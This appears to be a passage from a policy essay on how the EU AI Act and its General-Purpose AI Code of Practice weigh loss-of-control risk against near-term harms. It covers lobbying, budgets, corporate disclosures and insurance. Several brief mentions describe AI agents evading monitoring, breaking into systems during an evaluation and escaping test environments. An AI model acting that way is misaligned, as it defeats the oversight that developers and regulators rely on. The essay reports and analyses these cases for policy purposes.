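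The developer must also decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It sends the AI Office a report on its assessment before the model goes on the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out, and keeps monitoring the model after release. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

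Neither this developer nor the CV company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product. They differ mainly in who checks them (the AI Office for the developer, national authorities for the CV company) and when. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the model duties began, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Measured by binding duties, loss of control therefore currently ranks ahead of biased hiring software.

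CFG objected in 2024 that the Act relied on developers to test their own models and required no outside evaluation before a model's development or release. It thought correcting mistakes afterwards would probably be enough for models like GPT-4, but not for later models that could help create a pandemic or be stolen and stripped of their safeguards. The Code, published a year later, provides for independent external evaluations but still lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A firm with limited liability may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else, so a lot depends on whether the AI Office challenges those criteria.

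### The Code's four specified risks

Developers have some freedom to decide which systemic risks their model poses, but they must always assess four. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists them in its summary of the Code. The procedure is the same for each, though the tests differ. The questions in the last column are examples, not wording from the Code.

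| Specified risk | Closest wording in Recital 110 | A question that a developer might test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons | Can a novice with the model complete a step that normally takes an expert? |
| Loss of control | Control and human intent; self-replication | Does the model evade monitoring when this helps it to reach a goal? |
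| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Can the model break into a realistic test network unaided? |
| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation that threatens democratic values | Can the model talk people into choices that harm them? |

The Code's list of four risks reverses the usual order of priority, in which near-term concerns come first. Three of the four could kill people on a very large scale, and the fourth could help someone take or keep power. The list does not include discrimination or privacy loss. A developer must still consider risks to fundamental rights, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

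The Code also addresses the lack of any record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data, and ask developers to consider where current research trends lead. Developers must estimate when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing ones, and state their assumptions. Written estimates like these would show whether someone had considered a risk and judged it small. The AI Office receives them in full, but the public gets only summaries.

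The European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thought that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

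The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Many other signatories are smaller firms, for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are likely to matter. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by Article 55, so it has to show the Commission that it complies by other means.

### What the Act leaves out

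The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore use an AI system to control weapons without any assessment under the Act. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that civilians also use. The exclusion follows from the limits on the EU's powers, so it is weak evidence of how much the drafters worried about military AI.

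The exclusions for research could matter more for loss of control. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. But a model can escape control before it reaches the market. OpenAI's agents carried out their break-in of July 2026 during an evaluation.

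Article 55 narrows this gap, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the Code applies to the model's whole life. A developer that intends to sell in Europe therefore has to consider accidents in its own laboratory. Lawyers could argue about how this duty fits with the exemption for testing before release.

A company might also keep its most powerful model for internal use. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by using a frontier model only internally in Europe. However, a model that never leaves an American developer's offices appears to fall outside the Act, even though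 Europeans would share the consequences if it escaped.

### Counting risks in policy documents

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs AGORA, a database that labels AI laws and policies with the risks and harms they address. AGORA's entry for the AI Act has labels for nine risk factors and seven kinds of harm, although ETO had not yet validated them. The labels show that the Act covers a broad range of risks, but not how much weight it gives each one, because a subject gets the same label whether a law devotes one phrase or a whole chapter to it.

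A count can also make the EU seem to ignore extreme risks or to worry about them most, depending on which part of the text it covers. All ten bans in Article 5 concern near-term harms to people. Recital 110, however, lists eight groups of risks that "international approaches" have identified. Five of them cover misuse or control problems, weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and self-replication. Two cover discrimination, disinformation and privacy, and the last is a chain reaction, which either kind of problem could start.

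Counts also don't show why legislators chose their words. The first aim in Article 1 of the Act is "to improve the functioning of the internal market", but a law based on Article 114 needs such an aim, so its presence doesn't show that legislators cared most about trade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the same article in its preamble, even though it also bans AI for making child sexual abuse material. Similarly, the drafters may have used the phrase "international approaches" because they shared the worries about control that they found in international discussions, or only because they wanted EU law to keep up with those discussions.

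### Money and staff

The EU has announced far more money for building and using AI than for making it safe. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. Later that year, the EU added the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing power, data and skills, and the Apply AI Strategy, which promotes AI in industry and public services. The AI Office also invited bids in 2025 for outside help with evaluating safety, including a contract on loss of control.

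| Announced in 2025 | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | A target that includes about €150 billion from companies and investors, and a €20 billion fund for very large data centres |
| Apply AI Strategy | About €1 billion | Mostly money from existing EU programmes |
| AI Office safety tender | About €9 million | Outside technical help only, not salaries or research grants |

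On these figures, the Apply AI Strategy, whose money is mainly public, is about 110 times as large as the safety tender. This comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff and any safety research that the EU funds through its general science programmes. InvestAI is some 22,000 times as large as the tender, but that ratio means very little because most of the €200 billion is private money that the EU hopes to attract, and a data centre costs more than a team of testers regardless of how seriously anyone takes safety.

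The largest omission from EU budgets is developers' own spending. Article 55 makes developers pay for their own evaluations, safeguards and cybersecurity. Most product regulation works this way, so low public spending on a risk does not necessarily mean that a government considers it unimportant.

The AI Office's staffing matters more, because it needs enough people to check what developers send it. In 2025 it had a little over 125 staff, but only one of its units specialised in AI safety, while others worked on research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many staff could judge whether a developer's tests for loss of control were any good.

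In 2024, CFG thought the AI Office looked like a rebranding of existing Commission units, and regretted that it had no team to anticipate future risks. It also reported that private companies were offering up to ten times as much as the AI Office for technical roles. If pay is the main obstacle to hiring, a small safety team could be due more to the Commission's salary rules than to its priorities.

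The European Commission also presents regulation and growth as parts of one programme. It promises a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act, and refers to the AI Continent and Apply AI plans for the details. This could mean that commercial aims take precedence when they conflict with regulation, but it could equally be a way to reassure companies about duties that the Commission means to enforce.

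The EU imposes strict duties on mostly foreign developers and spends little public money on safety. The public-good theory predicts this combination if the EU is self-interested. But one would also expect it if officials take existential risk seriously and think the companies creating it should pay to control it.

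## How long-term risk was cut from or kept in EU rules

EU law might never have covered loss of control. In 2019 the Commission's advisers cut their warning about advanced AI to a few lines. The first version of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and in 2023 three governments tried to keep such rules voluntary. Since then, the law has continued to cover long-term risk, while protections against near-term harms have weakened. The drafts, position papers and lobbying records behind these decisions suggest that the pursuit of growth weakened the rules more than any competition between near-term and long-term risks did.

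### The expert group's warning

In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write voluntary ethics guidelines. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. That December the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, which included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns".

The members called these concerns speculative and perhaps very improbable, but thought the harm could be very great. Their examples were artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, they explained that a self-improving system might build a more powerful successor, which might build another, with no guarantee that human values would survive, even if the designers had built them in carefully. The members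 recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. They also admitted that they had not agreed on the subsection, and asked the public for its views.

More than 500 commenters responded to the draft, including two researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, who published their submission as *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI* (Avin and Belfield). Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that comments on AGI contradicted one another. She also reports that the group's members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting.

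The final guidelines of April 2019 contained much less and dropped the explanation of how a system could lose its values. A short paragraph on longer-term concerns and a footnote survived, although *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reported that only the footnote remained of the subsection. In the footnote, the members recorded that some of them saw superintelligence and similar developments as long-term risks, while many others thought this unrealistic. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, describe the paragraph as covering what people now often call existential risks.

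Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had worked on the subsection, blamed industry for much of what was wrong with the guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" and short-sighted, and listed AGI among the issues they left unsolved. He still thought they were much better than anything the United States or China had. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger draft wording that the group did not adopt, and in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment.

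The main opponents of the long-term subsection seem to have been academics. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Smuha adds that members' opinions on AGI often did not depend on whether they came from industry, universities or civil society. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, she writes, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one of them. The group tried to adopt its texts by consensus, which gave a few determined opponents a lot of power.

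Metzinger's complaint about industry applies better to the deletion of the term "red lines". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to define these red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included scoring citizens, identifying people by their faces, concealing that a system is AI, and research on autonomous weapons. An early version leaked, and Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* notes that by December the red lines had become "critical concerns". According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members had pushed to remove the term.

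Different opponents therefore got firm limits on near-term harms and most of the warning about long-term harms removed from the same document. The footnote also supports the theory that Europeans neglected existential risk because they thought it was small. It records that many of the experts had considered the scenario and rejected it. They gave no estimate of its probability.

### The 2021 proposal and its missing models

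The expert group also published policy recommendations in June 2019. It asked for new laws based on risk, and for a precautionary approach to AI that posed "unacceptable" risks or threatened substantial harm. Smuha and Yeung point out that the Commission ignored the request for precaution when it wrote its White Paper of February 2020. The Commission planned to treat AI much as it treats toys or radio equipment, with checks before sale for anything in a high-risk category and no new duties for the rest.

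Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh were among the critics of this plan. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they objected that any product outside the high-risk category could enter Europe freely and might then cause harm in an unexpected field, or only after some years. Their objection applies well to general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

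The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 refined the categories but still regulated AI by use. It had no rules for models like GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. The Commission probably left such models out because it used product-safety law as its template, and it may never have decided to reject rules on long-term risk. Critics mostly focused on other issues, calling for more uses on the banned and high-risk lists and for rights for the people whom AI systems affect.

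The Council added modest provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. Smuha and Yeung link them to the popularity of ChatGPT and other language models, but the Council document they cite is dated 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release. Governments had evidently noticed the gap in the rules before the public took an interest.

Parliament went further in June 2023 and demanded risk assessments and transparency from model developers. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* summarises the demands as a duty of due diligence, under which developers would have to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and limit their models' environmental impact. The rules that now cover loss of control therefore began largely as protection against near-term harms.

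### Three governments and Mistral

In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

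The governments gave three reasons:

- The rules were "untested norms", as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes them.
- The risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology itself, an argument reported in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.
- A code that bound only the largest providers, most of them American, could make customers trust smaller European ones less, as The Decoder explains.

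The argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves matters most for existential risk. It holds for many near-term harms, because a biased language model does more damage in a recruitment tool than in a video game. But it fails for loss of control, and so does the Act's sorting of AI by use. Regulating only uses would also make European companies that build on these models responsible for products whose most important component they could not inspect.

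Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed their governments to take this position. Mistral had opened an office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of relations with the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls his influence on the French position outsized. It also quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, who marvelled that he had said something one week and heard "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next.

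Parliament would not accept a law without binding rules for the most powerful models, and AI researchers warned the German government that dropping them would be a historic failure. The compromise of December 2023 set some transparency duties for all general-purpose models and reserved stricter ones for models with systemic risk. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but only as a way to comply with legal duties enforceable by fines. The computing threshold for the stricter duties was also high enough to exclude the models Mistral had released by then.

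Rules on near-term harms became weaker in the same negotiations. The Council had proposed letting companies judge for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list really was high-risk, and Parliament kept the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory called this a victory for lobbying by large technology companies.

Some supporters of the Act were glad that it did not mention extinction. In January 2024 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, which argues that good policy weighs costs against benefits and discounts distant or uncertain effects. The commentary accuses people who worry about extinction of applying no discount, so that one remote danger outweighs everything else, including AI's help against pandemics and climate change.

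Discounting greatly reduces the weight given to harms centuries away, but has much less effect on near ones. At 3 per cent a year, a loss fifteen years from now still counts for about 64 per cent of its value. The argument from discounting therefore works only against people who expect the danger in the far future, and many of those most worried about AI expect it soon. CEPS also concluded that the alarm had not swayed EU regulators. They had not taken up the word "extinction", but negotiators had already agreed on the systemic-risk duties that now cover loss of control.

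### Which risks the Code makes compulsory

The Act left the details of those duties to the Code of Practice, so the argument over which risks matter moved to the independent experts who drafted the Code. Their early drafts would have required every developer of a leading model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved large-scale discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a list of additional risks that developers could consider.

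Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had passed, and civil-society groups agreed. The text of the Act gives them some support, since its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and Recital 110 includes discrimination among the dangers.

The case for the change rests on another part of the same definition, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination against women isn't specific to them, because even a simple program from ten years ago can do it, though such a program can't help a novice make a pathogen. Discrimination is also illegal already, and the Act sets separate duties for the uses where it does the most damage, such as hiring and credit. On this view, the Code should focus on dangers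 that no other rule covers.

That reading of the definition is sound, but the point about separate duties became weaker in 2026, when the EU postponed them. Those duties also offer little protection to someone harmed by a chatbot's bias in a use that no list mentions. The final Code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, which is firmer than the March 2025 wording, but they must assess only the four specified risks in every case.

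Developers lobbied against the Code throughout. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers an investigation in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting. The weaker status of discrimination saved developers some work, but if they had controlled the outcome, they would hardly have kept compulsory tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, any of which could delay a model's release.

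### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness requested by the Commission. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because its companies faced too many overlapping rules. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold, the duties that cover loss of control. A year later he also called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, which address nearer-term harms.

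Growth also dominated the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Britain had devoted the first summit in the series, in 2023, to the dangers of frontier models. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private, and von der Leyen launched InvestAI. The joint declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, gave more space to access, jobs and the environment than to catastrophe. Speeches at the summit mentioned long-term risk less often than growth and, by a smaller margin, less often than present concerns, but the Act's duties did not change.

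That same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the damage. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspected biased software would no longer have had to prove from the outside how it worked.

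Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the directive's withdrawal in October 2026. He told MEPs that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments. He added that the AI Act and a revised law on defective products already covered part of the problem. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objected that a fine punishes a company without compensating its victims. He also thought fault would be especially hard to prove when an AI system had acted autonomously.

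The withdrawal mostly affected people trying to prove near-term harms. It made less difference to existential risk, which no liability law can address. Liability could still have made developers more careful about smaller accidents of the same type, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Its main argument for delay was that companies could not prepare for the high-risk duties without technical standards and official guidance, and both were late. The Commission itself had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* notes. Opponents saw the package as deregulation. The amended Act has the following dates:

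| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments changed more than dates. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* mentions a new definition of "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI in lifts, toys and other products is high-risk. The two new bans on AI-generated sexual material strengthened protection against near-term harms.

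The systemic-risk duties may have escaped postponement because they already applied. Another likely reason is that they affect few companies, since only a few developers, most of them foreign, have models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells expects the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models. Thousands of European firms build or use hiring, credit and medical software, so delaying the high-risk rules pleased many businesses within the EU.

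### Did long-term risk lose to present harms or to growth?

Long-term risk and near-term harms fared differently in each of the five decisions.

| Decision | Long-term risk | Near-term harms | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Cut to a paragraph and a footnote | Red lines softened to concerns | Academics against the first, industry against the second |
| Proposal, 2021 | No rules for models | Bans and high-risk duties | Habits of product-safety law |
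| Negotiations, 2023 | Binding duties for the largest models | Companies may judge whether they are high-risk | National industry |
| Code, 2025 | Three catastrophic risks compulsory | Discrimination in a weaker tier | Disputed |
| Competitiveness, 2025–26 | Duties kept | Liability law withdrawn, high-risk duties postponed | Growth and simpler rules |

Only in the Code did one concern fairly clearly displace the other, with existential risk taking priority over near-term harms. The Code is the best evidence in these records for the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Even so, victims of discrimination lost less from the Code's weaker tier than from the Omnibus, which delayed a whole system of duties for hiring software by sixteen months, and nobody justified that delay by citing extinction.

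In 2019 many of the experts rejected the long-term scenarios because they thought them unrealistic, not because they thought discrimination was more urgent. In 2023 the three governments opposed rules that would have covered both near-term and long-term risks. MEPs who want stronger rules now often cite both. In the October 2026 debate, Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who helped negotiate the Omnibus, said that colleagues on the left who wanted more rules were on a "different planet", because Europe's AI companies were already losing ground to American and Chinese rivals. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky replied that reports of AI agents escaping their test environments were a reason for stronger safeguards. Other critics of the Commission demanded compensation for victims.

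### What lobbying records can prove

Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and that 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) also used internal documents to show that large technology companies wanted weaker rules for foundation models and high-risk systems.

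The figures are good evidence of unequal access but poor evidence of influence, because a register seldom records what people asked for or whether officials agreed. One would expect companies to hold many of the meetings about a law that regulates them. The EU's registers also omit Mistral's lobbying in Paris, which may have been its most effective.

Showing that lobbying influenced policy would require evidence of a request, a later change that matches it, and a reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. Polu's remark provides the first two for the French government. The third is harder to show, since Macron had his own reasons to support a national AI champion, and Italy signed the joint paper without having a developer of Mistral's standing. Lobbying probably strengthened the French position, but it did not prevent binding rules. The same caution applies to submissions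 from people who worry about existential risk. Researchers from Cambridge advised the expert group in 2019, and the group's passage on long-term risk became shorter.

Mistral also had interests that it left out of its public arguments. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. That weakens any claim that Mistral was defending Europe's technological independence, though it doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

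A similar dispute about influence now concerns the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often gives great weight to humanity's long-term future. He described their focus on catastrophe as increasingly influential and contrasted it with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

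Critics fear that officials who share one view of the future will treat it as neutral expertise. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how people could start by assuming that AGI has some chance of arriving, then treat its arrival as given, and finally judge every other policy by whether it prepares for AGI. Because almost everyone wants to prevent extinction, a focus on preventing it looks impartial even when it takes attention from people whom AI is already harming.

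In the officials' defence, the safety unit exists to supervise systemic risk, and much of the early research on loss of control came from people in or near effective altruism, so an office that hired purely for expertise would still have many links to the movement. Loss of control also appears in the Act's recitals and in the Code, so the officials did not invent that priority. A link to effective altruism no more proves bias than an industry background proves that an official serves industry.

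Better evidence would come from how the unit uses its powers. If it pursued remote loss-of-control risks in leading models but ignored well-documented discrimination by the same models, the critics would have a strong case. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there are few decisions to examine.

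## What companies and trade associations put on record

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, but those listed on a stock exchange must describe their main risks in public. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) that false or incomplete statements in an American company's annual filing, the 10-K, can lead to fines, lawsuits and criminal charges. These filings are therefore better evidence of what a company treats as a risk than interviews with its chief executive. Companies have written far more about AI in their filings since 2020, mostly about dangers to their own business.

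### AI risks in annual reports

Britain is no longer in the EU, but its companies work under similar reporting rules, and detailed figures are available for them. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify what 1,362 listed companies wrote about AI in 9,821 annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. It tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release.

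Most of these passages contain little information. Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive only if the company explains how the harm would occur and describes a concrete response, such as spending £5 million to bring three systems into line with the AI Act. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports met that standard. Just seven reports in the whole collection mention harm that AI had already done, so the companies' silence about catastrophe reveals less than it seems to.

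Large American companies are disclosing AI risks more often. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies had reported one by August 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58 per cent for 2024. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* later put the 2025 figure at 83 per cent. It also found that only 2.7 per cent of directors disclosed expertise in AI. At that rate, a board of eleven would usually have no member with disclosed AI expertise to question a supplier's claims about a model's safety.

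| Risk from AI | British annual reports, 2025 | S&P 500 companies, to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 41.2% | 72% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.7% | 20% |
| Regulation | 20.5% | About 8% for changing rules alone |
| Reputation | 15.9% | 38% |
| Catastrophe | No separate category | No separate category |

The British figures for individual risks are rough. When Jaworski and Sutton checked the language model against a human reader, it was good at identifying passages about risk but often put them in a different one of the ten categories than the reader did. National security, the category closest to catastrophe, appeared in 2.7 per cent of the 2025 reports.

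Some companies may have written about catastrophe even though the study has no category for it. To test for gaps, Jaworski and Sutton had the model generate its own labels for 100 passages. It classified 96 of them, and every label fitted one of the ten existing categories. Companies therefore probably don't write about extinction often, but if one passage in a hundred were about it, a sample of 96 would still miss it about 38 per cent of the time.

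The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) covers the AI risks reported from 2023 to 2025 by companies in the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies. Most of these risks concerned cybersecurity, reputation, regulation or privacy. The closest to a large-scale disaster was a cyberattack that spreads from computers to factories and transport. The study has a category for "adverse consequences" and another for everything else, so a company's report about losing control of an AI system would probably be counted in one of those rather than separately.

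Smaller American companies follow the same pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 filings by American public companies of all sizes and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. About a quarter of the companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in describing their own business. Some may fear what rivals or criminals will do with AI, and others may have copied a paragraph that their lawyers recommended.

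### Why extinction is rarely material

Companies report what they judge to be material. Under American law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. EU law similarly requires large companies to describe the principal risks they face.

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of misleading customers so badly that the bank must pay €400 million in compensation. The expected loss is €20 million, and an investor who knows about it might prefer a rival with a better chatbot. Human extinction would destroy the bank, but it would also destroy the rival and kill the investor. Selling the bank's shares would not protect the investor, so even a true warning about extinction gives no reason to choose one company over another.

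Smaller catastrophes meet the materiality test more easily, because they hurt some companies more than others. A week without electricity would do more damage to a steelmaker than to a law firm. Extinction could also become material to a frontier developer indirectly, if fear of it led governments to stop the developer from selling its best model, which the developer would then report as a regulatory risk.

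EU sustainability rules add a second test. Under "double materiality", a company must also report its important effects on people and the environment, even those that do not affect its profits. The severity of a possible effect depends on how grave it is, how many people it reaches and how hard it would be to repair. For effects on human rights, severity counts for more than likelihood. Extinction would get the highest score on all three measures.

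The second test still rarely requires companies to report on extinction risk, because they report only effects connected with their own operations, products and suppliers. A hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments, for example, contributes almost nothing to that risk. The reporting standards also cover topics such as climate, pollution, workers and consumers, but have none for AI. A large frontier developer has a much stronger connection to the risk, so double materiality could in principle require it to report on loss of control. But few such developers are European, and in 2026 the EU limited the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

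Laws can make a risk material by attaching a cost to it. The Conference Board partly attributes the growth of AI disclosures in Europe to the AI Act, under which fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act's high-risk rules affect far more companies than its duties on loss of control do, so many more companies have a legal reason to write about bias and poor documentation than about loss of control.

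Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that American companies also under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators demanded more. The lack of disclosures about extinction is therefore weak evidence that directors have considered the risk and judged it small. It fits the theory about evidence standards better, because the reporting rules reward companies for describing losses they can trace and price.

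### Developers, users and insurers

Frontier developers discuss catastrophic risk, but mainly in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. All three set their thresholds at catastrophic harm, from which humanity could recover, so a developer can follow the policies without estimating the chance of extinction.

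A developer can also rewrite its own policy, so the policy is a weaker commitment than a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice makes that commitment somewhat firmer for developers that sign its safety chapter.

Companies that only use AI worry more about their suppliers. Of the British reports for 2025, 12.2 per cent mentioned a risk from third parties or the supply chain, up from 0.3 per cent in 2020. The suppliers that companies name are mostly a few large providers, led by Microsoft. A fault at one provider could therefore affect many companies at once, which is especially troublesome for insurers.

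Insurers' contracts show how they view a risk, and some insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers see a market in AI risk. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

The same technology can be easy or almost impossible to insure. A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing €1 million to an AI failure in a given year.

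| | Failures are independent | All companies use one model, which fails for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | €100 million | €100 million |
| Typical year | About €100 million | Nothing |
| Cost in a year so bad that only 1 in 200 is worse | About €126 million | €10 billion |

EU law generally requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The insurer in the second column would need €10 billion in capital for a product that brings in perhaps a little over €100 million a year in premiums, so it would probably exclude the risk or set a low limit on what it pays. If the chance of a shared failure were 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the failure would be rarer than once in 200 years, and the insurer would need no capital for it under this calculation. An insurer can therefore meet the capital rule without considering extinction or most other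 extreme outcomes.

An exclusion is also poor evidence that an insurer expects disaster, because insurers exclude losses they can't price or couldn't afford to pay, even if they think those losses are unlikely.

### What business asked of the EU

European executives have been much more specific about regulation than about catastrophe. In June 2023, soon after Parliament called for obligations on model developers, more than 150 of them signed an open letter against its version of the AI Act. The signatories, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, argued that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without effectively addressing the challenges ahead. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body.

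In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The pause would have covered duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, delaying rules on loss of control as well as rules on biased hiring software. The Commission kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule and later proposed postponing only those for high-risk systems.

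The large trade associations concentrated on the high-risk duties. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, and DigitalEurope, which represents the technology industry, supported giving companies more time to prepare because the technical standards were late. DigitalEurope also objected to overlaps between the Act and existing rules for products such as machinery and medical devices. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, had called in 2025 for a wider pause.

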